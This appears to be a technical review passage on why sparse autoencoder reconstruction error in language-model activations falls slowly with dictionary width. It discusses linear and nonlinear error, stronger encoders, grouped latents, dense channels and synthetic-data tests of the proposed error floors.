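They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through a model and skipped the start of each passage, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000. All three models have fewer than 5,000 dimensions, so overfitting was unlikely.

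One regression predicts only the size of the error, ‖x − x̂‖², from the activation. Engels and colleagues report that it explains 70 to 95% of the variation in size, although their layer-by-layer results are lower in the first few and last few layers. Multiplying a small SAE's error size on each token by one fixed number also predicts a larger SAE's error size on the same token well, so wide and narrow SAEs have large errors on the same tokens.

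A second regression uses a matrix B to predict the whole error vector. It explains 15 to 72% of the error, with the share falling as the width or L0 grows. B does more than correct the length of Gemma Scope reconstructions, which are about 10% too short. A pure length correction would point along x, but the cosine similarity between B's predictions and x is only about 0.5.

The prediction Bx is the linear error, and what B fails to predict is the nonlinear error. Dividing the nonlinear part by the variance of the activations gives

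nonlinear FVU = E‖x − x̂ − Bx‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

This leaves out a constant offset in the regression. Least squares makes the two parts uncorrelated, so their shares of the variance add up to the total FVU.

At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, the nonlinear part of the FVU stayed roughly constant as the SAEs widened at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. Engels and colleagues saw the same pattern on individual tokens. At the other four layers they tested across widths (5 and 19 in the 2B model, 9 and 31 in the 9B model), the nonlinear part fell somewhat with width. This trend is less certain because Gemma Scope has fewer SAEs at those layers.

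### What nonlinear error measures

It is tempting to read "nonlinear error" as the part of the activation that has nonlinear structure. The algebra doesn't allow this. With I for the identity matrix,

x − x̂ − Bx = (I − B)x − x̂

so finding the best B for the error is the same problem as finding the best matrix, I − B, for the SAE's output. Apart from its sign, the nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's output that no linear map of the activation can predict. However strange an activation is, it is a linear function of itself, and it can contribute to nonlinear error only through what the SAE does with it. An SAE that always outputs the mean has no nonlinear error at all, and neither does a perfect one.

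For the circle from the theory section, with one active latent out of three or more, symmetry makes the linear part of the error F² and the nonlinear part F(1 − F), where F is the total FVU. The linear part is therefore a fraction F of the error, and this fraction shrinks as the SAE learns and F falls.

| Latents on the circle | Total error | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
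| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| 8 | 5.0% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 1.3% | under 0.1% | 1.3% |

Before the SAE has learned the circle, its error is entirely linear. A coarse set of latents removes most of the error and makes the remainder nonlinear. Finer sets then shrink the remainder towards zero.

A real SAE learns thousands of features. As it widens, some features enter the coarse stage and add nonlinear error, while others are already past it and lose some. The total nonlinear error can stay level over a long range of widths even though the error of every learned feature is falling. Nobody has shown that this happens in the Gemma SAEs, but there is some evidence of coarse tiling in other models. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that 12 latents of a published SAE contribute most to the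 ring that the months of the year form in Mistral-7B's activations.

The word "roughly" also allows for a slow decline. The seven widths at layer 20 span a factor of 64. If the nonlinear FVU fell as n^(−0.04), the exponent Gao and colleagues measured on random noise, it would drop by only 15% over that range, which would be easy to miss in a plot. Unfinished training could also hide a decline of that size if it adds nonlinear error, since the widest SAEs had a quarter or less of the tokens they needed by the GPT-4 rule.

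If the nonlinear FVU really did stay constant at every width, the method's total error could never fall below it, since the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. The best possible dictionary would not have this floor, because its error, including the nonlinear part, goes to zero as width grows.

### A model with a dense component

The horizontal line and the power law that Engels and colleagues extended to wider SAEs divide the error into three bands. The lowest is the nonlinear error. Above it is the linear error that remains even at the power law's asymptote. The top band is the removable error, which they attribute to features the SAE has not learned yet.

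They explain the bands with a simple model of an activation:

x = (sum of sparse features) + Dense(x)

Dense(x) stands for anything that a few directions can't capture, such as Gaussian noise. An SAE learns the most common features, each slightly wrongly, and learns none of the dense component. Its error is then

x − x̂ = (absent features) + Dense(x) + Introduced(x)

where Introduced(x) is the error the SAE makes on the features it has learned. If the absent features lie nearly at right angles to the learned ones, a linear map can read them straight off the activation, so they count as linear error. Engels and colleagues propose that most of the linear error is absent features plus Dense(x) and that most of the nonlinear error is Introduced(x), and their check on synthetic activations broadly supports this.

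The model accounts for several findings. Wider SAEs have fewer absent features, so their errors are less predictable from the activation. Errors on single tokens carry over from one SAE to the next because Dense(x) and Introduced(x) hardly change. But the model assumes that Introduced(x) stays constant with width, and in the circle example Introduced(x) first rises and then falls.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) provide independent support for the idea that absent features make up much of the linear error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, they trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models using only medical text, at the same widths as Gemma Scope. Their SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. A narrow subject has fewer features to learn, so an SAE of a given width should miss fewer of them. The comparison slightly favors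 the medical SAEs because narrow text is also easier to reconstruct, but it shows linear error shrinking without any increase in width.

Dense(x) is harder to pin down. If it is isotropic, a sparse code can capture very little of it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) includes a proof that a TopK code over D perpendicular directions captures at most K·ln D / D of such a component. With K = 60 and the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma 2 9B, that is about 14%. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can capture more, but only at the very slow rates derived in the theory section, so the band would be a floor in practice.

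SAEs do capture some dense signals, however. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines Gemma Scope latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. We therefore can't assume how much of Dense(x) wide SAEs leave behind. Engels and colleagues infer this amount from the gap between their two extrapolated curves, but that gap may not exist if the total error keeps declining slowly.

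### Does nonlinear error differ in kind?

Engels and colleagues also tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error behave differently. One test relies on the fact that a linear probe can easily predict the squared length of a sum of sparse features. If the features are at right angles and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength s_i, the squared length of the activation is the sum of s_i² over the features present, which is exactly the dot product of the activation with one fixed vector. Across 329 SAEs, a linear probe predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly. It was notably worse at predicting the squared length of the nonlinear error than that of the linear error.

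In another test, they took an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, whose error splits into linear and nonlinear parts of about equal size, and trained a new SAE on each part for about 100 million tokens. The new SAEs left about 59% of the variance unexplained on the nonlinear part and 54% on the linear part. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote an explanation of each new latent and used it to predict when the latent would be active. The latents from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher.

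These results fit the claim that nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features, but the tests favour the linear part. If x is a sparse sum of features, then the linear error, Bx, is also a sparse sum of the same features at the same strengths, with only their directions changed. A new SAE should find that structure easier to learn than the mistakes of an old SAE. Even so, the new SAE left more than half of the linear part unexplained. A gap of five points between two SAEs is also small.

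The two parts differed much less in their effect on the language model. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction, ran the model with the result and measured how much of the lost performance this recovered. Each part recovered about as much as its size would predict, with the linear part perhaps slightly ahead. So if a floor of nonlinear error exists, it affects what the model does.

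### Stronger encoders

One way to test for a floor set by the method is to keep the dictionary and replace the encoder. Engels and colleagues froze the decoders of the layer 20 SAEs and chose the active latents with gradient pursuit, which adds latents one at a time and readjusts their strengths as it goes. For each token, it used as many latents as the original SAE had activated. The total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear FVU hardly changed.

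This is one of the few such experiments that cover a range of widths. If the saving were the same percentage at every width, the fitted floor would fall by that percentage and the exponent would not change. In that case, the encoder would account for only a small part of the floor. But gradient pursuit is an approximate search, and it had to use a dictionary optimised for the old encoder, which might differ from one trained together with a better encoder.

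*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) compared several searches on frozen decoders of a compressed SAE design and got the best reconstruction from orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the latent that best matches the activation, refits the strengths of all latents chosen so far, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the activation, and repeats on the remainder until it has k latents. The paper's main SAEs were trained on only 200,000 tokens, so these results are weak evidence of how much a search would improve reconstruction in SAEs trained on billions.

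Theory gives a reason to expect one-pass encoders to have trouble at large widths. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyses when a single round of scoring can tell active features from inactive ones. Suppose k features of strength 1 are active and all directions are random. An inactive latent's direction overlaps slightly with each active one, and these overlaps add up to a random score of typical size √(k/d). With k = 32 and d = 768 this is about 0.2, far below the 1 that an active latent scores. But the encoder has to reject every inactive latent, and the largest of their scores grows with their number. It is about 0.8 among 16,384 latents and about 1.1 among 16 million, so at the larger width the highest-scoring inactive latent typically scores above an active one.

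A search that subtracts each chosen latent before choosing the next suffers less from this interference, because it removes the interference as it goes. Vompa finds that such subtraction helps more on language models, where a few active features are much stronger than the rest, than on vision models, where the strengths are more even. The argument has gaps as an explanation of the fitted floors, because trained directions aren't random, larger models have more dimensions, and a wrongly chosen latent still overlaps with the activation and removes some error. But it does identify an encoder error that grows with width, which is required for a scaling curve to bend.

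Several groups have built the search into training. A matching-pursuit SAE, as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) defines it, has no separate encoder and selects its k latents one at a time, each based on the remaining error. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) restates the classical guarantee that each further step lowers the error as long as part of it lies in the span of the dictionary's directions, and that the reconstruction converges to the best one those directions allow. The guarantee covers adding steps, which means increasing k, but not widening the dictionary at a fixed k.

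According to *Shaped SAEs* (2026), selecting latents by matching pursuit improves reconstruction of language-model activations. It has not improved results on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, or reduced feature absorption, where a feature's main latent does not activate and other latents represent the feature instead. It also takes k passes instead of one.

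A smaller change to the encoder helps too. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, replaced the fixed activation function of trained SAEs with an adjustable one that has 20 parameters, then fine-tuned the result. The error fell at equal sparsity on three language models, whether the SAE started as a ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK design, so the usual encoders evidently lose some accuracy. This loss would put a floor under the error only if it persisted or grew with width. To show that, someone would have to train one of these designs at several widths and refit the curve.

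### Earlier layers and larger k

Engels and colleagues had more success using information from elsewhere in the model. The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the residual stream at layer 19 and the outputs of attention and the MLP. Each of these three terms has its own Gemma Scope SAE, and linear regressions on the outputs of those SAEs explained 6 to 10% of the error at layer 20 and 4 to 14% of its nonlinear part.

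This lowers the error without widening the dictionary, but not at equal sparsity. Each extra SAE adds about 60 active latents per token, so the combined description uses at least twice as many. Engels and colleagues tried only the 16,000-latent SAEs, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold at larger widths. The layer 20 SAE's own output did better still, predicting half of the nonlinear error. They warn that this figure may mislead, since the nonlinear error is partly a function of that output. The identity above strengthens the warning because it shows that the nonlinear error is entirely a part of that output, so the two must be related to some extent.

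Raising k is the most dependable way to reduce the error, and the nonlinear FVU falls too. By the GPT-4 formula, an SAE with a million latents and k = 32 leaves 35.6% of the variance unexplained. Quadrupling its width would reduce that to 32.4%, while quadrupling k would reduce it to 27.7%.

Studies of other kinds of network agree about the direction. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the residuals of SAEs with 8,192 latents by 10 to 31% on caption and image embeddings from 14 model set-ups. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that quadrupling the width at an L0 of 16 changed the explained variance on two sets of satellite image embeddings by less than 0.01, about as little as changing the random seed did. This is weak evidence of a floor for one of the two sets, because its leftover error was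 already tiny. A reconstruction with a cosine similarity of 0.99 misses only about 2% of the squared length, so a change of just under 0.01 could be nearly half of the remaining error.

None of this directly concerns the fitted constant, which is specific to a given k and falls only slowly as k grows. In the GPT-4 formula, most of the gain from increasing k comes from the removable part of the error.

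### Latents with several dimensions

If many features are rings or other shapes that need several directions, a dictionary of single directions has to cover each one piece by piece. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when a feature fills d_i dimensions and only k < d_i latents are active, the number of latents needed to reconstruct it to within a distance ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d_i − k)/k). The squared error therefore can't fall faster than n^(−2k/(d_i − k)) as the number of latents n grows, which is the same form as the bound for isotropic data in the theory section. If k = d_i, d_i latents can reconstruct the feature perfectly.

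Their remedy, SASA, groups the latents so that the SAE switches whole groups on or off, and every latent in an active group can take any strength. They trained SASA and ordinary TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with the same data, the same L0 and the same number of decoder directions (12,288 in the comparison below). They measured how much performance the language model loses when the reconstruction replaces the activation, on a scale where replacing the activation with zeros loses 100%.

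| L0 | Loss with TopK | Loss with SASA | Active SASA groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3% | 4.2% | 5 |
| 60 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 10 |
| 120 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 20 |
| 240 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 40 |

At equal L0, SASA does about three times worse. So even if the floor exists because SAEs don't allow multi-dimensional latents, allowing them in this way has not helped at these widths.

The comparison is harsher on SASA than it looks. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) explains why for a similar design: an ordinary SAE can combine any latents, whereas a grouped one has to take them in blocks. At an L0 of 120, specifying which latents are active takes about 970 bits for the TopK SAE and only about 160 for SASA. SASA compares better if we count active groups instead of active latents, since with 20 groups it loses about as much as TopK does with 30 latents. But SASA then needs 120 activation strengths and TopK only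 30, so this count favors SASA.

To avoid this problem, *Structuring Sparsity* counts all the bits needed to describe an activation at a fixed accuracy, including the strengths, the leftover error and a share of the dictionary. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave a shorter description than single directions at every width and sparsity tested. The best block size shrank somewhat as the dictionary widened. Perhaps a wide dictionary of single directions partly compensates by tiling, though the result doesn't isolate the cause.

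Grouping improved other things that interpretability researchers care about, such as identifying which member of a family is present. With 24,576 directions and an L0 of 120, one SASA group identified the member, such as which weekday, 86% of the time, while the best ordinary SAE managed 69% with up to six latents. Improving reconstruction can even make features worse. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives a toy case in which k is smaller than the true number of active features, and a trained SAE reconstructs better than the correct dictionary by blending features that tend to occur together. An error that looks irreducible at a fixed k may therefore partly result from keeping features separate.

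A different multi-dimensional design, the mixture of factor analysers, describes each activation by the region of space it falls in and a few directions specific to that region. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that one such mixture explained about 55% of the variance at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, while the SAEs kept for the main experiments explained more than 85%. *Structuring Sparsity* suggests that the mixture does worse because it treats each activation as belonging to one region, when the activation is really a sum of several features.

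### A dense side channel

Engels and colleagues suggest another design, in which a few directions are always available and don't count toward the sparsity limit. Delisle and Tan built the smallest version, which does this for only the dominant direction. At equal k, it made a large difference only in Qwen-2.5-7B.

The comparison is close to fair, because the channel adds only one number per token to the 64 allowed. By the GPT-4 formula, one more active latent would lower the error by roughly 0.3%, which is less than even the smallest reported gain, 0.8%. Where the dominant direction was strongest, the bypass also reduced the damage to the language model by up to 44%.

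If the dense component in the model of Engels and colleagues were mostly one direction, the bypass should have produced a large gain everywhere. With 64 active latents, standard SAEs leave 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, and the bypass removes little of it in most models. Any dense component must therefore be spread over many directions. A channel with ten or a hundred dimensions might capture more of it, but each dimension would add a number per token that nobody has tied to a recognisable feature. A channel as wide as the activation would reconstruct it perfectly by copying it, without explaining any of it.

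Delisle and Tan also measured released SAEs and found that in Gemma Scope 2 the FVU outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the total FVU, so a floor fitted to those SAEs would roughly double if the FVU excluded that direction. Their own SAEs all had four latents per dimension, so their results don't show whether a bypass would straighten the scaling curve or only lower it.

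## Synthetic data: experiments where the answer is known

Engels and colleagues model an activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense remainder. Nobody can check this directly on a language model, because its true features are unknown. With synthetic data, the experimenter chooses the features, how often they occur and how strong they are, and so knows before training any SAE how much the best dictionary would leave unexplained. If the error still falls slowly or levels off, the cause is either a property the experimenter built into the data or something in the SAE.

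The usual method, which *SynthSAEBench* describes in detail, starts with a list of unit-length feature directions, each with its own probability of being active. Each active feature gets a random strength, and the activation is the sum of the active features. Correlated random numbers determine which features are active, so some tend to occur together. The data contain no noise or curved surfaces unless someone adds them. Adding one component at a time can show that it is enough to flatten a scaling curve, but not that language models contain it.

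### Purely sparse data

SAEs can leave a lot of error even on data made with the plain recipe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so a dictionary of this width could match the data perfectly. The JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs explained only 67 to 73% of the variance and found almost none of the true features. (BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that shares its budget of active latents across a batch.) An ordinary TopK SAE found nearly all the true features, but only in one of the two data regimes tested.

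Some of that error would remain even if the SAE had the right directions, because interference is severe here for a one-pass encoder. With 20 features of strength 1 active in 100 dimensions, the highest-scoring inactive latent typically reaches about 1.5, while active latents average 1. The experiment shows that an SAE can leave about 30% of the variance unexplained on data with neither noise nor curvature. However, this is a harder case than a language model, where 32 latents are active in 768 dimensions or more, and the experiment used a single width, so it can't show the shape of a scaling curve.

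### Gaussian noise and the mixed-structure hypothesis

Gao and colleagues tested the opposite extreme by training SAEs on data with no structure, random Gaussian vectors. The vectors had 768 dimensions, about as many as GPT-2 small's activations, and k was kept at 32. The error fell with width as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) on the real activations. At the rate for noise, each doubling of the width removes less than 3% of the error, and halving the error would take about 30 million times as many latents.

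They hypothesized from this contrast that activations contain a spectrum of components with different amounts of structure, with pure noise at the far end. Less structured components should have worse scaling exponents. Widening an SAE would then reduce the structured error first, so the remaining error would consist increasingly of the part that hardly shrinks.

Fitting a mixture like this can produce a floor that isn't there. The usual formula gave a floor of 0.15 to the floorless curve in the statistics section, which combined the two measured exponents, because the constant is the formula's only term for error that barely changes.

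If real activations contain noise, the error from it might shrink even more slowly than the error on pure noise, because the structured features also need active latents. If the 32 active latents point along orthogonal features, they capture only 32/768 of the noise by chance, about 4%. The rest stays unexplained until the dictionary is wide enough to hold several versions of each feature, each tilted towards a different part of the noise.

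The hypothesis also fits another of their results. At k = 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed wider SAEs to reach the same error and had worse exponents. Larger models generally have more dimensions, and the bound for isotropic data gets shallower as dimensions are added at fixed k. This is weak support, though, because larger models presumably also represent more features, which would make error fall more slowly with SAE width even without noise.

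The noise experiment shows that unstructured data can produce a very slow decline. Gao and colleagues did not report a test on a mixture with a known share of noise, which is the case their hypothesis is about.

### Recovering noise that someone put there

Engels and colleagues did test mixtures, but to check whether their split into linear and nonlinear error reliably measures the dense part of an activation and the error that an SAE introduces on features it has already learned.

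They began with a Gemma Scope SAE from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (16,000 latents, L0 about 68) and replaced each real activation x with the SAE's own reconstruction of it, x′. This gave them realistic activations that were known to be sparse sums of known directions. They then passed x′ through the SAE again and changed three things:

- To imitate narrower SAEs, they masked some of the latents.
- To imitate a dense component, they added Gaussian noise to x′.
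- To imitate introduced error, they added Gaussian noise to the SAE's output.

The method worked on these data. The variance that the SAE and the linear map together left unexplained formed a horizontal line, as it had for real SAEs. Across noise levels, the correlations between the added noise and the method's estimates of it were as follows.

| Noise added to | Estimated dense part | Estimated introduced error |
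|---|---|---|
| the activation x′ | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| the SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each kind of noise mostly ended up in the estimate meant to capture it. But these correlations show only that the estimates rise and fall with the true amounts. They would be just as high if every estimate were half the true amount. Engels and colleagues also point out that, given the 0.14 correlation, some of the dense part may leak into the nonlinear error.

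The test also can't show that introduced error stays constant as a real SAE widens. The experimenters set that error by hand, and training a smaller SAE would place latents differently than masking a larger one does. Every feature in this synthetic data also has exactly one latent, so no feature is tiled by several latents.

### Why the test failed on random vectors

The method failed when Engels and colleagues tested it on synthetic activations. They summed random vectors in 4,000 dimensions, drawn from a set of 100,000 whose sizes or frequencies followed a power law, with about 100 active at a time. They masked some of the vectors to imitate an SAE that had not learned them. They added no noise, so the nonlinear error should have been zero however many vectors they masked. Instead, the explained variance plotted against the number of masked vectors formed a parabola, with its lowest point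 in the middle.

A short calculation reproduces this shape. Let F be the share of variance in the masked vectors, which is also the FVU of the imitation SAE. If the masked and unmasked vectors both spread evenly over all 4,000 dimensions, a linear map cannot separate them, and the best linear prediction of the masked part is F·x. This prediction explains F² of the total variance and leaves F(1 − F), which is zero when F is 0 or 1 and peaks at 25% when half the variance is masked. So features missing from the SAE look like nonlinear error when they overlap with the learned ones.

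This matters for the horizontal line in the Gemma results, because F(1 − F) changes slowly over much of its range.

| Total FVU | Linear part, F² | Nonlinear part, F(1 − F) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 16% | 24% |
| 30% | 9% | 21% |
| 20% | 4% | 16% |

Widening an SAE until its total error falls from 40% to 30% would cut the linear part by almost half and the nonlinear part by an eighth. On a plot, this would look much like a shrinking linear error on top of a roughly constant nonlinear one, even though the SAE introduced no error.

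Real features probably don't overlap this much. The Gemma SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60 splits its error about evenly, which under this formula would require an FVU of 50%. A Llama SAE of the same width had an FVU of about 35% with far fewer active latents, so the Gemma SAE probably has an FVU well below 50%, and the linear part of its error is then larger than random overlap allows. Engels and colleagues likewise attribute the mismatch to the random vectors, which lack the structure of SAE latents, and cite earlier work in which random vectors were poor stand-ins for activations.

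That defence assumes that a model's true features are arranged like the latents of a trained SAE. But trained latents are the directions an SAE found, and the dispute is about the part it didn't find. If the missing features overlap more with the learned ones than SAE latents overlap with each other, the nonlinear line is too high and the estimated dense part is too small. It is safest to read nonlinear error as an upper limit on the error an SAE introduces, as Engels and colleagues say for the case where the subspaces are not cleanly separate.

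### Surfaces with dimension and curvature set by hand

In the Gemma models, layers with higher intrinsic dimension also have higher curvature, so the fits can't separate the two. Zaher and colleagues separated them by building 150 surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. Each surface is the image of a cube of d-dimensional points z under

x(z) = Uz + (a/√m) · Σ v_j cos(w_j·z + φ_j)

The first term maps the cube to a flat surface. The second adds m = 256 random waves, each pushing the surface in its own direction v_j, and the amplitude a sets how strongly they bend it. The intrinsic dimension d ranged from 4 to 16 and, independently, the amplitude ranged from about 0.3 to 5, except for thirteen exactly flat surfaces with a = 0.

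The amount of bending varies widely. By a rough calculation for d = 10, the waves contribute between 1 and 2% of the variance at the smallest amplitude and over three quarters at the largest.

The experiments used TopK SAEs trained on every surface, with k = 32 and widths of 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 latents. At every width, each step used fresh points, and training continued until every surface's error had either improved by less than 1% over four checks or fallen below 0.001, with a limit of 20,000 steps. This avoids the main worry about the Gemma Scope SAEs, which is that the widest ones probably stopped training too early.

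For each surface, they measured the slope of the log-log curve over the five widths and the error at 4,096 latents. The table shows how much of the variation each property explains (R²) over the 113 curved surfaces with d of 7 or more.

| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Dimension mostly determines how quickly error falls as width increases, and curvature mostly determines how much error remains at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with errors below 2 × 10^−5.

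Zaher and colleagues started their regressions at d = 7 because the error they wanted to study doesn't limit the SAE on lower-dimensional surfaces. By the count in the theory section, k active latents can follow a surface's bend as well as its flat part only if d + d(d + 1)/2 is no greater than k. With k = 32, this holds for d = 6, where the sum is 6 + 21 = 27, but not for d = 7, where it is 7 + 28 = 35.

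Flatness helps an SAE only when k, the number of active latents, is at least as large as the dimension of the data. None of the flat surfaces had more than 16 dimensions, so 32 active latents could always span them. Gaussian noise is also flat, but SAEs do badly on it because it fills 768 dimensions. Zaher and colleagues treat noise as the extreme case of high intrinsic dimension, which seems right.

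### A proxy for the floor

Zaher and colleagues correctly call the error at 4,096 latents a finite-width proxy, not a limit. It includes any error that wider SAEs would remove, and it is comparable between surfaces only because the SAEs for every surface had the same widths and training rule.

The gap between the proxy and the limit could be large. The flat-patch argument in the theory section implies that an ideal dictionary on a curved surface has an error proportional to the squared curvature times n^(−4/d). Going from 4,096 latents to a million would cut this error to a quarter on a 16-dimensional surface and to about a twenty-fourth on a 7-dimensional one. The formula also predicts the pattern in the table, since dimension sets the slope of the error curve and curvature sets its height. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a floor that rises with curvature from an error that also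 rises with curvature but that more latents would remove.

Zaher and colleagues attribute the shallower slopes of Gemma's curved layers to higher floors, but the synthetic results fit poorly with that explanation. The synthetic slopes were also fitted without a constant, so if curvature raised the floor, it should have made these slopes shallower too. Curvature explains only 9% of their variation.

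This may be because all the error in these data comes from bending, as the flat surfaces show. Stronger bending would then multiply the whole curve, including any floor, without changing its slope on log-log axes. In a language model, error from curvature would add to error from many other sources, and if it shrank slowly, stronger curvature could flatten the total curve. That is plausible, but this experiment doesn't test it because each dataset has only one surface. The experiment also gives each SAE 32 active latents for 128 dimensions, or 25%, whereas 50 active latents in Gemma 2 2B are about 2% of the dimensions and have to represent many features at once.

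### Spheres, shells and a floor made by the penalty

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on single synthetic surfaces to measure how many latents an SAE would use. The ReLU SAEs used an L1 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each unit of latent strength. On a circle, the loss kept falling as the SAE tiled the circle with more and narrower latents, and it levelled off only after dozens of them. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, where every point has the same length, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. Between 100 and 10,000 latents, the loss on spheres of dimension 6 to 8 fell with an exponent of only about 0.05.

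That is close to the 0.04 that Gao and colleagues found on noise, but the two numbers measure different things. The loss of Michaud and colleagues includes the penalty, which widening the autoencoder cannot remove. For a point of length 1, the lowest loss for a reconstruction of length r is (1 − r)² + λr, which is smallest at r = 1 − λ/2 and then equals λ − λ²/4. With λ = 0.1, as in their ReLU experiments, the loss can never go below 0.0975. Of that, only 0.0025 is reconstruction error, and the rest is the penalty for using latents.

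An ideal one-latent code on such spheres would have an exponent of around 0.3. At least some of the difference from the measured 0.05 must come from measuring the slope of a curve that includes a constant. The measured exponent is therefore a poor estimate of how quickly reconstruction improves on a curved surface, but the experiment is a clear example of a training objective that creates a constant.

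The early plateau mentioned in the theory section came from points with lengths between 0.5 and 2, which form a thick shell instead of a hollow sphere. Both kinds of SAE had apparently learned a set of axes, with one latent for each direction along each axis, and adding more latents made no difference. Michaud and colleagues consider the shell more realistic because features in real models vary in intensity. A curve measured only on shells would flatten very early because of the solution that training found, even though finer tilings with lower error exist.

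### Which of these structures do real activations contain?

Noise, curved surfaces, a sparsity penalty, varying lengths and an encoder that picks the wrong latents can each slow or stop the fall in an SAE's error as its width grows. The resulting curves look much alike over a realistic range of widths, so identifying which of these causes shape the published fits requires other evidence.

Michaud and colleagues looked for tiling in real SAEs. If many latents covered one surface, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, latents were closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be, but few were extremely close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one SAE they examined, all of those neighbours were dead. In the vision model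 Inception-v1, a larger share of latents had near-duplicates, which could reflect tiling or just duplicated latents.

This is evidence against dense tiling of circles and other low-dimensional shapes in Gemma. It is less informative about surfaces with 15 to 26 dimensions, where neighbouring latents are far apart even in a large dictionary. If 262,144 latents covered a 20-dimensional surface of roughly unit size, neighbours would be about half a radian apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.86.

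They also tried to work out whether SAEs would tile common surfaces instead of learning rare features, which in their model depends on the exponents a and b from the theory section. They suggest that a is 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often Gemma Scope latents activate. But the frequencies they measured fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and the slope in their own formula is −(1 + a), so a would have to be negative. They call their other estimate, from the scaling exponents of language models, highly speculative, and they leave the question open.

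There is some direct evidence that activations mix different kinds of component. Gao and colleagues found that the latents of a GPT-2 small SAE fall into two loosely separated groups. About a quarter of them lie mostly in a subspace with a quarter of the dimensions and respond to a narrow range of tokens, while the rest occupy the other three quarters of the dimensions and can respond to a much wider range. That fits the idea of a spectrum. But they didn't measure a scaling exponent for each subspace, and comparing the two exponents would come much closer to testing the hypothesis than the noise experiment does.

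None of these studies reports the more basic check of training SAEs at many widths on data with a known error floor, fitting A·n^(−α) + B to the errors, and comparing B with that floor. The reconstructions that Engels and colleagues used as synthetic activations would suit this test because a dictionary of 16,000 latents can reproduce them exactly, so the correct floor at that L0 is zero. If the usual fit gave a floor of several percent on such data, some of the published floors would probably be artifacts of the same procedure. Adding known amounts of noise would then show how much of B reflects noise, and over what range of widths.
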